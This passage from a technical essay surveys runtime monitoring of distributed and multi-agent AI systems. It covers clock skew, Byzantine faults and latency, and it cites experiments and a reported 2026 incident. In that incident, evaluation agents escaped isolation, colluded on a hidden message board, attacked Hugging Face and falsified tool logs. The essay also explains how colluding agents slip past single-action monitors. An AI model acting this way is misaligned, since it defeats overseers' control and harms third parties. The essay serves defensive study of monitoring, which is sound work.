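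The guarantee against misses also depends on the clocks staying within the assumed bound. If the monitor assumes a maximum skew of 0.05 seconds and the clocks have drifted 0.2 seconds apart, it will rule out some event orders that occurred. *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems (Technical Report)* (2020) considers monitors that have no precise value for the bound. Its system model sets no limit on message delay. Slow messages do less harm here than bad clocks, because the timestamps determine the order and a late message only postpones the verdict.

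Complicated requirements are also difficult to monitor because their parts may each be possible but not true together. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) analyses this problem for signals that change continuously. Suppose drones A and B stopped their motors at nearly the same time, so that either could have stopped first. A monitor that checks "A stopped before B" and "B stopped before A" separately and combines the answers would wrongly accept that both are true. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of every clock alignment that makes each part true, which soon takes too much computation. Koll and Abbas instead restrict the specification language so that at most one side of an "and" may contain temporal operators. Their method works on stored traces and returns all the moments at which the requirement could have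 been satisfied. An approximate version handled up to 50 agents.

### Byzantine faults and mission STS-124

A faulty component can also give different agents different information. Four general-purpose computers on the Space Shuttle voted to detect errors, so three could exclude a fourth that disagreed. They received data over shared buses from several interface units, including FA2 in the rear of the vehicle.

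Goodloe and Pike describe a diode failure in FA2 during launch preparations for mission STS-124. Computer 4 received erroneous data from the unit, and the vote excluded it. Three seconds later the same happened to computer 2. The flight rules required both computers to be powered down. When FA2's built-in test equipment was queried, the vote excluded computer 3 as well, leaving only computer 1. All three excluded computers were working, while the faulty unit had stayed in service. Engineers stopped the launch, traced the problem to FA2 and replaced it.

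Goodloe and Pike consider this behaviour consistent with a Byzantine fault, in which FA2 sent different values to different computers. If FA2 had sent obviously corrupt data, each computer could have rejected it. If it had sent the same wrong value to all four computers, they would have agreed and none would have been voted out. A Byzantine fault makes working receivers disagree, and at least one of the conflicting values looks valid.

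The designers probably assumed that a shared bus would deliver the same value to every computer. A weak transmitter can break this assumption by sending a signal halfway between 0 and 1, which receivers may read differently. Checksums do not always detect this. In an example by Driscoll and colleagues that Goodloe and Pike reproduce, one bit of a message and two bits of its checksum are ambiguous. Two receivers can then read different messages, each with a matching checksum.

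A monitor on the Shuttle's data bus could not have detected this reliably, because it would have been one more receiver. A single monitor with a dedicated bus could have compared copies from all four computers. Either computer 4 or FA2 might have caused the first disagreement, but a second computer disagreeing over FA2's data would have pointed to FA2. This comparison works only if the monitor and its links are sound. A copy damaged in transit is more likely to cause a false alarm than a miss, because a miss would require the damage to turn a wrong value into the right one, or the monitor to accept values that differ.

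Distributed monitors can compare the values too, but one of them may have a Byzantine fault. Suppose monitors A, B and C work correctly and monitor D is faulty. D reports to A and B that its computer received 85, but reports 75 to C. If the monitors exchanged no further messages, C would have a different set of values from A and B and might reach a different verdict.

An agreement protocol adds a round in which the monitors pass on what they received from each other. For D's value, A has 85 from D, 85 from B and 75 from C. B has the same three values, and C has 75 from D and 85 from both A and B. All three take the majority, 85. This may not be the value D's computer received, but all three monitors use it and so will reach the same verdict. With only A, C and D, the protocol would fail, because A would have 85 from D and a report from C that D had sent 75, and could not determine whether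 C or D was faulty. In general, tolerating f Byzantine monitors takes at least 3f + 1 monitors, unless messages carry signatures that cannot be forged.

This protection against rare faults requires extra components, so common faults occur more often. Ten components that each fail once in 100,000 hours will together produce a failure about once in 10,000 hours. Goodloe and Pike speculate that the Shuttle's designers judged Byzantine faults too improbable to justify the added complexity. They also cite an argument that such faults, though rare, are much more common than engineers generally believe.

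### Monitors that may crash

Without a common clock or a limit on delay, monitors cannot distinguish a crashed monitor from a slow one. This makes crashes difficult to handle, even though they seem milder than Byzantine faults, in which a monitor sends conflicting values instead of nothing. Francalanza and colleagues describe research by Fraigniaud and others on this case, in which the surviving monitors must reach a verdict. Since any monitor may be the only survivor, none can wait for the others before giving its opinion.

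Suppose that every request to a drone must have a reply, and that three monitors have each observed one event. Monitor A observed a request, B observed the reply to it, and C observed a second request with no reply. If A receives nothing from B or C, it has to report "violated", because they may have crashed and the request may be unanswered. But B was only slow. It reads A's report, combines it with its own observation and reports "satisfied". If one "violated" verdict is enough to raise an alarm, A's verdict now causes a false one. If B's verdict always overrides A's, C needs a way to override B's, because the unanswered second request violates the requirement again.

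Numbered opinions solve the problem in this example. A reports "violated, 1", B reports "satisfied, 2" and C reports "violated, 3", and whoever combines the opinions uses the verdict with the highest number. The additional opinions show which verdict replaces which, information that a plain "violated" or "satisfied" cannot convey.

Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring in Distributed Systems*, proved that, for some properties, no algorithm can avoid this difficulty. For n monitors and any k up to n, some property needs at least k different opinions, and k + 1 are enough for it. Two opinions are therefore not enough for every property. The result depends on the lack of timing guarantees. If every working monitor were certain to report within a second, A could wait a second and treat any remaining silence as a crash.

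### Verdicts when observations are missing

When a message is lost, a monitor has to judge an incomplete trace. A cautious monitor considers every complete history that agrees with the observations it received. It reports "violated" if all of these histories violate the property, "satisfied" if all of them satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For a drone with a height limit of 120 metres, the readings 80, missing and 121 show a violation whatever the missing value was. The readings 80, missing and 112 are inconclusive because the missing value could have been above 120.

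Known limits on the missing data can make a verdict possible. The ten customer-service agents, for example, may refund at most $100 per order and $1,000 a day in total. Suppose one refund is missing from the log at the end of the day. If the recorded refunds add up to $880, the true total is at most $980, so the agents kept to the daily limit. If they add up to $950, the true total could be as high as $1,050, so the verdict is inconclusive. This reasoning is valid only if something other than the incomplete log enforces the limit per order.

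Checking every possible history can take too long, so a monitor may evaluate each part of a requirement separately and mark the parts with missing data as unknown. This is safe but less precise. If an altitude reading is missing, "the drone was above 100 metres" and "the drone was at or below 100 metres" are both unknown. A monitor that combines these results would also mark "one or the other" as unknown, although it is true in every possible history.

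Francalanza and colleagues also describe algorithms by Basin and others that can reach verdicts even when some messages are missing or arrive out of order. The algorithms can handle crashes too, by treating a crashed computer as one whose messages have all been lost.

The monitor must first notice that a message is missing. If agents number their messages, a gap in the numbers reveals a loss, unless the lost message was the last one. Agents can solve this by sending messages regularly, even when they have nothing new to report, provided that there is a limit on how late these messages can arrive. A monitor that keeps using the last value it received, as in the preliminary design for four spacecraft, treats missing data as evidence that nothing has changed.

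A verdict can also be inconclusive for two reasons. The first is that the outcome is still open, as when a drone has not yet exceeded its height limit but may still do so, and later readings can settle it. The second is that a past reading was lost, and later readings cannot replace it unless the drone stored the value and can send it again. A useful monitor report would distinguish the two cases and, for a lost reading, identify the agent and the period so that an operator knows which data to recover.

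## Coverage: what each arrangement can and cannot see

A lost reading leaves a gap in the trace. Even when every message arrives, a monitor can miss a violation because it never receives the relevant information, deletes it too soon or has no property that describes the violation. Coverage therefore depends on which agents and channels the monitor observes, how much history it keeps and which violations its properties describe. For AI agents, the channels include messages to other agents, tool calls, network traffic and the reasoning that a language model writes out before it acts.

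### Four parts of coverage

Suppose a company forbids its AI agents from publishing customer data. Agent A reads a customer's complaint in a private file and sends a summary to agent B. An hour later, agent B puts the summary on a public web page. Agent A has permission to read customer files and agent B has permission to publish pages, so a permissions check would not detect the violation.

A monitor that covers only agent B receives the published text but has no record of the private file. A monitor that covers both agents but reads only their tool calls records the file being read and the text being published, but not the message that links them. A monitor that reads every channel but keeps only the last 30 minutes will have deleted its record of the first half of the leak by the time the second half happens. A monitor with a complete record of both agents does not report the leak if the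 only property it checks is a spending limit.

Full coverage in one part does not make up for a gap in another, because detection requires all four. Let a be the share of possible violations for which the monitor covers the necessary agents, and let c, h and p be the corresponding shares for channels, history and properties. Total coverage then lies within these limits:

max(0, a + c + h + p − 3) ≤ coverage ≤ min(a, c, h, p)

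If each share is 90%, total coverage is between 60% and 90%, and about 66% if the gaps are independent. Total coverage cannot exceed the smallest share, so a monitor whose properties describe only 20% of possible violations cannot detect more than 20% of them, even if it records everything. These shares also assume a fixed set of violations. If agents move their activity to a channel that nobody monitors, coverage falls even if the monitor doesn't change.

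A monitor sometimes runs its check before the information it needs exists. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caregiver who asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 without disturbing anyone's rest. A monitor can compare the robot's plan with the rest hours before the robot sets off. Finding out that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building. Whether the robot keeps to its speed limit in a dimly lit corridor can be checked only with measurements taken on the way.

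Bensalem and colleagues conclude that safe operation needs at least three layers of checks, one for each stage. If each layer works with a probability of 99%, the probability that all three work is at least 97%, by the lower limit above adapted to three parts. Their argument rules out a single check at a single moment, but one monitor could still receive the information from every stage and check it as it arrives. They would count this as three layers inside one component. They leave systems with several agents as an open problem.

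### A shared budget

Suppose a company allows its two AI agents to spend at most $100,000 between them. Each agent has a local monitor, which checks that the agent has not spent more than $100,000. If each agent spends $60,000, both monitors report compliance, even though the company has spent $120,000. Each monitor has access to every channel and the full history of its own agent, and evaluates its property correctly.

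Each of two agents can take an action that is valid in the state that it can read, but the two actions together can break a rule about the whole system. Database researchers call this failure write skew. Sterling (2026) describes a version of it with purchases of $45,000 and $60,000 in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*.

To prevent the overspending, agent A's monitor needs only one number from outside, the amount that agent B has already spent or has approval to spend. It does not need agent B's messages, its reasoning or the purpose of its purchases. If s_A and s_B are the amounts committed so far and r is agent A's new request, the monitor can approve the request when

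s_A + s_B + r ≤ 100,000

The number must be current, so the monitors must handle requests one at a time, as a shared gateway must for refunds. They must also receive each request before the agent pays.

Sterling's solution is a design called Agentic Redux, in which only one central component can change the shared state. Each agent receives the part of the state it needs and proposes changes. The central component has the whole state, checks each proposal against a fixed list of rules, and records every decision in a log from which nothing can be deleted. Given two proposals of $60,000, it would approve one and reject the other, recording the budget rule as the reason.

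Sterling proves that this arrangement preserves the rules whatever the agents propose, including proposals caused by an error or a malicious instruction. The proof covers only changes that go through the central component, so, as with a shared gateway, an agent could still overspend by another route. A human supervisor can also approve a change that breaks a rule.

Dividing the budget in advance removes the need for a global view. Agent A gets a limit of b_A and agent B gets a limit of b_B, with b_A + b_B ≤ 100,000. If s_A ≤ b_A and s_B ≤ b_B, then s_A + s_B ≤ 100,000. Each local monitor can enforce its own limit without exchanging messages, so the method keeps working when the network fails.

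Local monitors block some spending that the global rule allows. With limits of $50,000 each, agent A cannot spend $60,000 even if agent B needs only $30,000 and the total would be $90,000. The agents can avoid some of these blocks by transferring unused allowance. Agent B's monitor could lower its limit to $40,000 and then send a message that lets agent A's monitor raise its limit to $60,000. Lowering agent B's limit first ensures that the agents cannot overspend if the message is lost, although $10,000 of the budget would go unused.

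In general, local properties L₁, …, Lₙ can replace a global property G if

L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ → G

This works well for limits on a sum, such as money or electrical power. It also works when designers can assign each item to one agent. For example, if only one agent may pay a given invoice, preventing a double payment does not require comparing records between agents. It does not work when nobody can list the dangerous combinations in advance, as with two harmless-looking changes to a program that together create a security flaw. It also requires a known set of agents. If an agent could start ten copies of itself, each with a new allowance of $50,000, the local limits would no longer protect the total.

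### One compromised agent and two colluding agents

Experiments with AI agents confirm that a monitor that checks single actions can work well against one agent and fail against two. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent systems. In one test, several coding agents work at the same time on different problems in the same software project. The researchers either compromise one agent, which then tries to covertly insert a security flaw, or have two agents collude. An attack counts as successful if a language model judges that at least one agent carried out a harmful action.

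The simplest monitor in the test is a language model that judges each action with no memory of earlier ones. The "guardian" also uses the history. The other two defences are security instructions in the agents' prompts and a separate model that summarises tool output to keep malicious text from the agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
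|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor of single actions | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian with history | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model for tool output | 48% | 24% |

The monitor that checked single actions prevented most attacks by one compromised agent but had no effect on attacks by the colluding pair. Hagag and colleagues say this is because each colluding agent's tool calls can appear harmless in isolation. The guardian's history did not help either. More history can help against collusion only if it includes both agents' actions and the monitor can recognise the combination as a violation.

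The published intervals are consistent with only 50 trials for each figure in the table. With the monitor of single actions, the 95% interval for the colluding pair's success rate runs from 19% to 44%, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Collusion also succeeded less often than the other attack to begin with, so even a perfect monitor could have lowered its success rate by only 30 percentage points. Still, the monitor lowered the compromised agent's success rate by 60 points more than the pair's, with an interval from 40 to 80.

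The monitor also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents could try again, and the share of tasks they completed did not measurably change. A stricter threshold for blocking removed these false alarms, but the compromised agent then succeeded in 30% of attempts instead of 12%. The separate model for tool output, however, reduced the share of software problems the agents solved by 9.2 percentage points, whether or not there was an attack.

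The ranking was different when users asked agents to do something harmful in a web browser. Security instructions reduced the success rate of these requests from 36% to 7%, slightly below the 10% with the monitor of single actions and the 9% with the guardian. A single request or action can reveal this kind of violation, so observing one agent is enough. In a second collusion test, about assigning software tasks, the colluding agents gained no measurable advantage even without a defence, so the test provides no evidence about whether monitors can detect collusion.

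All the attacks followed fixed templates. A real attacker could adapt to the monitor, so the 12% is probably optimistic.

### A team of guards

A monitor can also cover more by reading messages as well as tool calls. *QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard that intercepts both and has four components. A state tracker records facts such as "this information is sensitive" and "this action publishes content". A policy verifier checks these facts against formal rules, while a threat watcher maintains a risk score for each agent. A referee then allows or blocks the message or action.

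Yang and colleagues compare QuadSentinel with ShieldAgent, a single guard that runs its checks only when an agent calls a tool. If a compromised agent sends a malicious instruction to another agent, QuadSentinel can block the message before it arrives, while ShieldAgent can react only once an agent tries to use a tool.

QuadSentinel has four components, but it is a central monitor because they all help to judge one stream of intercepted events. Its experiments therefore test a division of labour within one monitor and provide little evidence about distributing monitors across a system.

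On a benchmark of business tasks in web applications, QuadSentinel detected 10.1 percentage points more of the unsafe cases than ShieldAgent and wrongly blocked 1.0 point fewer of the safe ones. However, Yang and colleagues describe the agents as a multi-agent system only in their other benchmark, AgentHarm, so the gain on web tasks is weak evidence that reading messages between agents helps.

Another test on AgentHarm removed parts of the guard to measure what each contributes. In the full system, a small language model makes the first ruling and a stronger one reviews every decision to block. The reported percentages correspond to 88 harmful and 88 harmless tasks. The full system stopped 75 of the harmful tasks, missed 13, and wrongly blocked 2 harmless ones. When a single model ruled without a second review, the guard stopped all 88 harmful tasks but also blocked 30 harmless ones. The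 second review apparently corrected most of the false alarms but let some harmful tasks through.

The review is more worthwhile when harmful tasks are rarer. In the test, half the tasks were harmful, and the review prevented 28 false alarms but added 13 misses. It was therefore worthwhile unless a miss was more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. If only one task in 100 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the review would prevent about 3,150 false alarms and add about 15 misses per 10,000 tasks. It would then be worthwhile unless a miss was more than about 210 times as bad as a false alarm.

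Yang and colleagues treat a refusal as a block, so their count of detected tasks includes any that the agents refused by themselves. The guard alone may have detected fewer than 75.

To save computation, the state tracker normally updates only the facts that seem most relevant to the current event and those required by a particular tool's rules. It treats all other facts as unchanged, so it can miss a violation that depends on one of them. When the tracker updated every fact at every step in the test, the guard still detected 85.2% of harmful tasks, but it blocked 7.4% of harmless tasks, up from 2.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant information that misled the later components.

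### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments. The agents had no direct internet access and were not meant to communicate with each other. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

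Most of what is known about OpenAI's monitoring at the time comes from OpenAI's August technical report. METR's investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were, so its findings do not confirm this part of the account.

OpenAI did monitor its research infrastructure. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in the same kind of evaluation, which were using an internal software package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had made the service unavailable, another alert led responders to evidence that someone had taken control of it with administrator rights. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with additional restrictions and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

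Agents set up a new board the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next reported alert came on 19 July and concerned activity in its own infrastructure. Its staff did not connect the agents with the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board around 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

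The largest gap in the channels monitored was the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and less on research workloads such as these tests. It had also left its product safeguards out of the tests, to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on recorded runs with one of these safeguards, a model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI reports that the safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

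But reading more channels would not have closed the gap in the properties being checked. The agents were supposed to be isolated, meaning that no run should exchange information with another. By 27 June, responders had found the message board, which was evidence that agents were breaking this requirement. OpenAI writes that the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This suggests that such contact did not yet count as a serious violation in itself. OpenAI is now developing escalation criteria that include unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.

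### What one agent's trace could reveal

A local monitor that read only one agent's reasoning could, in many cases, have detected that the agent was exceeding its task. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon took part.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a violation of a global property such as isolation. When agents discovered the board, they often wrote in their reasoning that they had found other agents. A monitor that read only one such agent's reasoning could have detected the broken isolation. Monitoring reasoning can therefore reduce the number of agents a monitor needs to cover, at least when the agents write openly about what they have found.

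The attack's organisation was much harder to recognise from one trace. A single agent assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed parts of it on. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the group useful information. Such a failure might look ordinary in the agent's own trace. A monitor would need the messages, and preferably the traces of several agents, to recognise it as part of a joint effort.

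Even when this data is collected centrally, it still has to be checked. OpenAI later gave METR the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models for the analysis, because people could not read so much material. They report that the AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable. A monitor would have to reach its verdicts while such a fleet was running, probably with less computation per agent.

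Designers can partly compensate for a monitor's limited capacity by choosing which runs it examines closely. In OpenAI's tests, closely monitoring only the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, 22% of the evaluation's 898, would have covered 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were also more likely to use the board when they were allowed more reasoning. But OpenAI identified these patterns afterwards, and a monitor that concentrates on them could miss an incident with a different cause.

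The record that a monitor reads may also be false. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the recorded tool activity in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out more extensive falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR examined. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the automated scorer would not read it. Their reasoning may therefore have been more reliable than the recorded tool calls in this incident.

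### Monitoring reasoning and sequences of actions

OpenAI now plans to monitor the reasoning of its models in all workloads where they are connected to tools. Its monitors also examine tool calls and sequences of activity, so they cover more channels and a longer history. But a sequence from a single run contains only one agent's part of a joint action, such as the collusion between coding agents in ORBIT.

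OpenAI states that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI is judging its own system on a known incident, and it acknowledges that hindsight has made this type of behaviour easier to find in past runs. A stronger test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not examined. The alerts of June and July also show that staff may not stop a run even when an alert reaches the right people.

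OpenAI's report gives no false alarm rate for the new monitors. Even a low rate matters at the scale of AI training, because a monitor that raised one false alarm in 10,000 runs would produce 100 in a million runs, and staff would have to investigate each one to tell it from a real alarm. Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the model writes it in a form that people or other models can understand, and while that text reflects what the model goes on to do. If either condition fails, the monitor still receives the text but loses much of its coverage.

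## Latency: detecting a violation in time to act

Even a monitor that covers every relevant agent and channel cannot prevent harm if its verdict comes too late. Let t_harm be the time from the first observable sign of a violation to the harm itself. A monitor can prevent the harm only if

t_observe + t_transmit + t_decide + t_respond < t_harm

Observation ends when a sensor or log has recorded the behaviour. Transmission includes the time taken to send data to the monitor and to send the command back. Decision ends with the verdict, and response ends when the corrective action has taken full effect. Detection latency is measured only up to the verdict, so a monitor with low detection latency may still be too slow if the response takes a long time.

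Designers need to know the worst case for each delay. If a radio link usually takes 0.3 seconds to deliver a message but occasionally takes 3 seconds, the average is a poor guide to whether a monitor can stop a drone in time.

### A drone near its boundary

Suppose a drone is 30 metres from the edge of its permitted airspace and flying straight towards it at 15 metres per second. It will cross the boundary in two seconds unless it brakes. If braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. That leaves 7.5 metres, or half a second of flight, for everything that has to happen before braking begins.

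The table compares a monitor on the drone with one at a ground station. All the delays are assumptions.

| | Onboard monitor | Remote monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Sending the reading | negligible | 0.30 s |
| Decision | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Sending the command | negligible | 0.30 s |
| Motors start to brake | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Total delay before braking | 0.20 s | 0.80 s |
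| Distance flown during the delay | 3 m | 12 m |
| Braking distance | 22.5 m | 22.5 m |
| Drone stops | 4.5 m before the boundary | 4.5 m beyond it |

Both delays are well under two seconds, so a designer who forgot to account for braking would have approved the remote monitor too. The remote monitor would work if each radio trip took at most 0.15 seconds, or if the drone flew no faster than about 13.7 metres per second.

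Spare time also helps avoid false alarms. The onboard monitor has 0.3 seconds to spare, enough to wait for up to six more readings before acting on a suspicious one, while the remote monitor has no time to wait for any. He and Schumann's runway monitor tolerates short deviations for the same reason, but its ten-second rule would take too long here.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

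A blocking monitor holds each action until the monitor approves it. An action that would itself cause harm therefore cannot do so before the verdict, however long the verdict takes. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards has to meet the latency condition.

How soon a monitor must detect a violation depends on how quickly the harm occurs and whether it can be undone. If an AI agent sends a payment to a criminal's account, the harm may be complete within a second, and only a blocking monitor can prevent it. If the agent copies 10,000 customer records to an outside server at 100 records a second, a review that stops it after 20 seconds protects 8,000 of them. If it wrongly edits a document that has a stored earlier version, a review the next morning may be soon enough, because someone can restore the old text.

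A blocking monitor can also approve every step of a harmful sequence. Dantas and colleagues find that the guarantees of runtime monitoring for AI agents cover only single steps or short horizons. A later review can examine more of the sequence, so it may detect a violation that the blocking monitor approved step by step.

Blocking delays every action. For a task of 200 actions, a language model that takes half a second per check adds 100 seconds. AgentSpec's rules, which take a few milliseconds, would add less than one second, and a person who takes three minutes per approval would add ten hours. If only ten of the 200 actions are hard to reverse, the language model could check those ten before they run and review the rest later, which reduces the added time to five seconds.

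False alarms also accumulate. A blocking monitor that wrongly stops one action in 1,000 will interrupt about 18% of 200-action tasks at least once. The delay itself can be dangerous. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres while waiting half a second for permission to swerve away from a collision.

The agents' availability also depends on the monitor. A blocking monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If it fails closed, meaning no action can proceed without it, the agents are down for those hours too. If it fails open, they keep working without protection, and an attacker has a reason to make it fail.

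OpenAI monitors its own research models largely after the fact. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewer model checks the company's most advanced training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Since a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

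Alerting and responding take further time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set a target of 30 minutes between the monitoring system flagging concerning activity and an alert. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. If these delays add to the wait for the next check, an action taken just after one check could be followed by about 90 minutes of further activity.

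Whether 90 minutes is short enough depends on the harm. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face through its newer monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If that is right, staff would have had ample time to prevent the breach, but the alert would have come too late to prevent the escape.

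### Runtime assurance and Simplex

A drone in flight needs some command at every moment, so rejecting a command is not enough. Runtime assurance also provides a substitute. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) defines runtime assurance as a way to operate a system safely even when some of its components are not reliable or verified enough by current certification standards. Such components may still be worth using because they perform better under normal conditions.

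In this arrangement, a complex controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, is the trusted fallback. A monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to leave the states from which the fallback can keep it safe, and a switch gives the fallback control before that happens. The fallback may only be able to hover or land, so switching to it can mean abandoning the mission.

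Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed the original concept under this name by 2002. It resembles the Simplex architecture from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Both check that an advanced controller stays within a set boundary, and both must predict a violation early enough to switch safely. Clark and colleagues hope this will move the burden of proof from the complex controller, which nobody can test exhaustively, to the mechanism around it.

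### Where to put the switching threshold

The switch must happen while the fallback can still succeed, which may be long before the system becomes unsafe. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with two aircraft that must stay more than five miles apart. When continuing straight ahead would lead to a conflict, the aircraft's relative positions determine whether a left turn, a right turn, or either one would avoid it. From some positions, none of the three maneuvers prevents a conflict, even though the aircraft may still be more than five miles apart. The monitor must trigger the switch before the aircraft reach such a position.

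For the drone, the fallback can succeed as long as the distance to the boundary is at least the braking distance. But the complex controller stays in command during the delay, and the monitor cannot assume that it will hold its speed. In the worst case, it accelerates towards the boundary. If v is the speed, D the total delay, b the greatest acceleration, a the braking deceleration and e the largest error in the measured position, the monitor must trigger the switch at a distance of at least

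vD + ½bD² + (v + bD)² / (2a) + e

The first two terms are the distance flown during the delay, and the third is the braking distance from the higher speed. With b also at 5 metres per second squared and no position error, the threshold is 28.7 metres for the onboard monitor and 49.7 metres for the remote one. In a field 100 metres across, the remote monitor would take control away from the complex controller when the drone was about halfway across. A position error of 2 metres raises the onboard threshold to 30.7 metres, so a drone 30 metres from the boundary should already have switched controllers.

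Switching early is safe but gives the complex controller less room to do what it was designed to do. Clark and colleagues therefore want the permitted region to be large enough for an adaptive controller to adapt. Calculating that region exactly is often impossible. For systems that combine continuous motion with discrete modes, such as "cruise" and "turn left", no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system can reach a given state, even within a very simple class of these systems. Engineers use approximations instead, and a safe approximation has to err towards switching too early. The monitor must also finish its calculation in flight, and the time this takes is part of D.

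A monitor can also restrict a system without stopping it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a Collins Aerospace design for an aircraft that taxis using a neural network's estimate of the centreline, much like the system He and Schumann studied. The monitor estimates the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing or motion sensors, whichever is available and most reliable at the time. It then commands "normal", "slow" or "halt" based on both where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

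In a demonstration, the engineers deliberately trained the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides cover individual runs, so they show that the design can work but not how often it fails.

### The standard ASTM F3269

ASTM International standardised this approach for drones. The 2017 edition, F3269-17, sets out methods "to safely bound flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Its basic requirement is that monitoring and an assured response keep the aircraft within safe bounds even when a complex function does something its designers did not intend. Cofer treats a learned component as such a function.

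The standard was intended to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration to accept monitors and architectures built this way as sufficient protection. A manufacturer could then change the complex function, along with its electronics and sensors, without having the whole aircraft recertified each time its uses changed. This would be especially valuable for learned components, which developers expect to retrain.

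But the approach is worthwhile only if the monitor and the fallback are easier to verify than the component they guard, and Cofer warns that they may not be. A geofence is simple, but a monitor that has to recognise every pedestrian may be as complex as the controller it monitors.

### Agents without a safe fallback

Software agents often have no clear fallback. Stopping, the obvious choice, can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving a customer database to a new server and has switched off the old one, stopping leaves customers with no service. Continuing may also be unsafe, and a person who takes over will need time to find out what the agent has done.

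Designers can prepare for violations by making an agent's work reversible. An agent moving a server, for example, could copy the data first, keep the old server running and switch over in a single step that a monitor can block. Designers can also add a restricted mode, in which the agent may read files and report to staff but not change anything. Like a hovering drone, the system then stays in a state that people can tolerate while they decide what to do. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be properly undone.

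The threshold is also harder to define for software agents. A drone's speed and acceleration limit how soon it can reach the boundary, but a software agent can go from reading harmless files to deleting a database in its next action. ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate the risk of a future violation, and this estimate can partly substitute for distance to the boundary. Designers can also impose a rate limit. If a fleet can refund at most $100 a minute, refunding $1,000 takes at least ten minutes.

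Isolation also gives monitors more time to detect an agent, because the agent has to get through several barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when the company is less confident in a model's behaviour. The escape and the breach in July were 30 hours apart, which suggests how much time isolation can provide, though the next attack may be faster.

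### The load on a central monitor

Decision time depends on how busy the monitor is. Suppose 1,000 agents each make two actions a second, and a central monitor takes half a second to judge each one. The average number of judgments in progress is the arrival rate times the time per judgment:

1,000 × 2 × 0.5 = 1,000

If 2,000 actions arrive each second and each judgment takes half a second, the monitor must be able to run at least 1,000 judgments at once, and more in practice because actions arrive in bursts. If it can run only 950, it completes 1,900 a second while 2,000 arrive. After ten minutes, 60,000 actions are waiting, and a new one waits over half a minute before its judgment starts.

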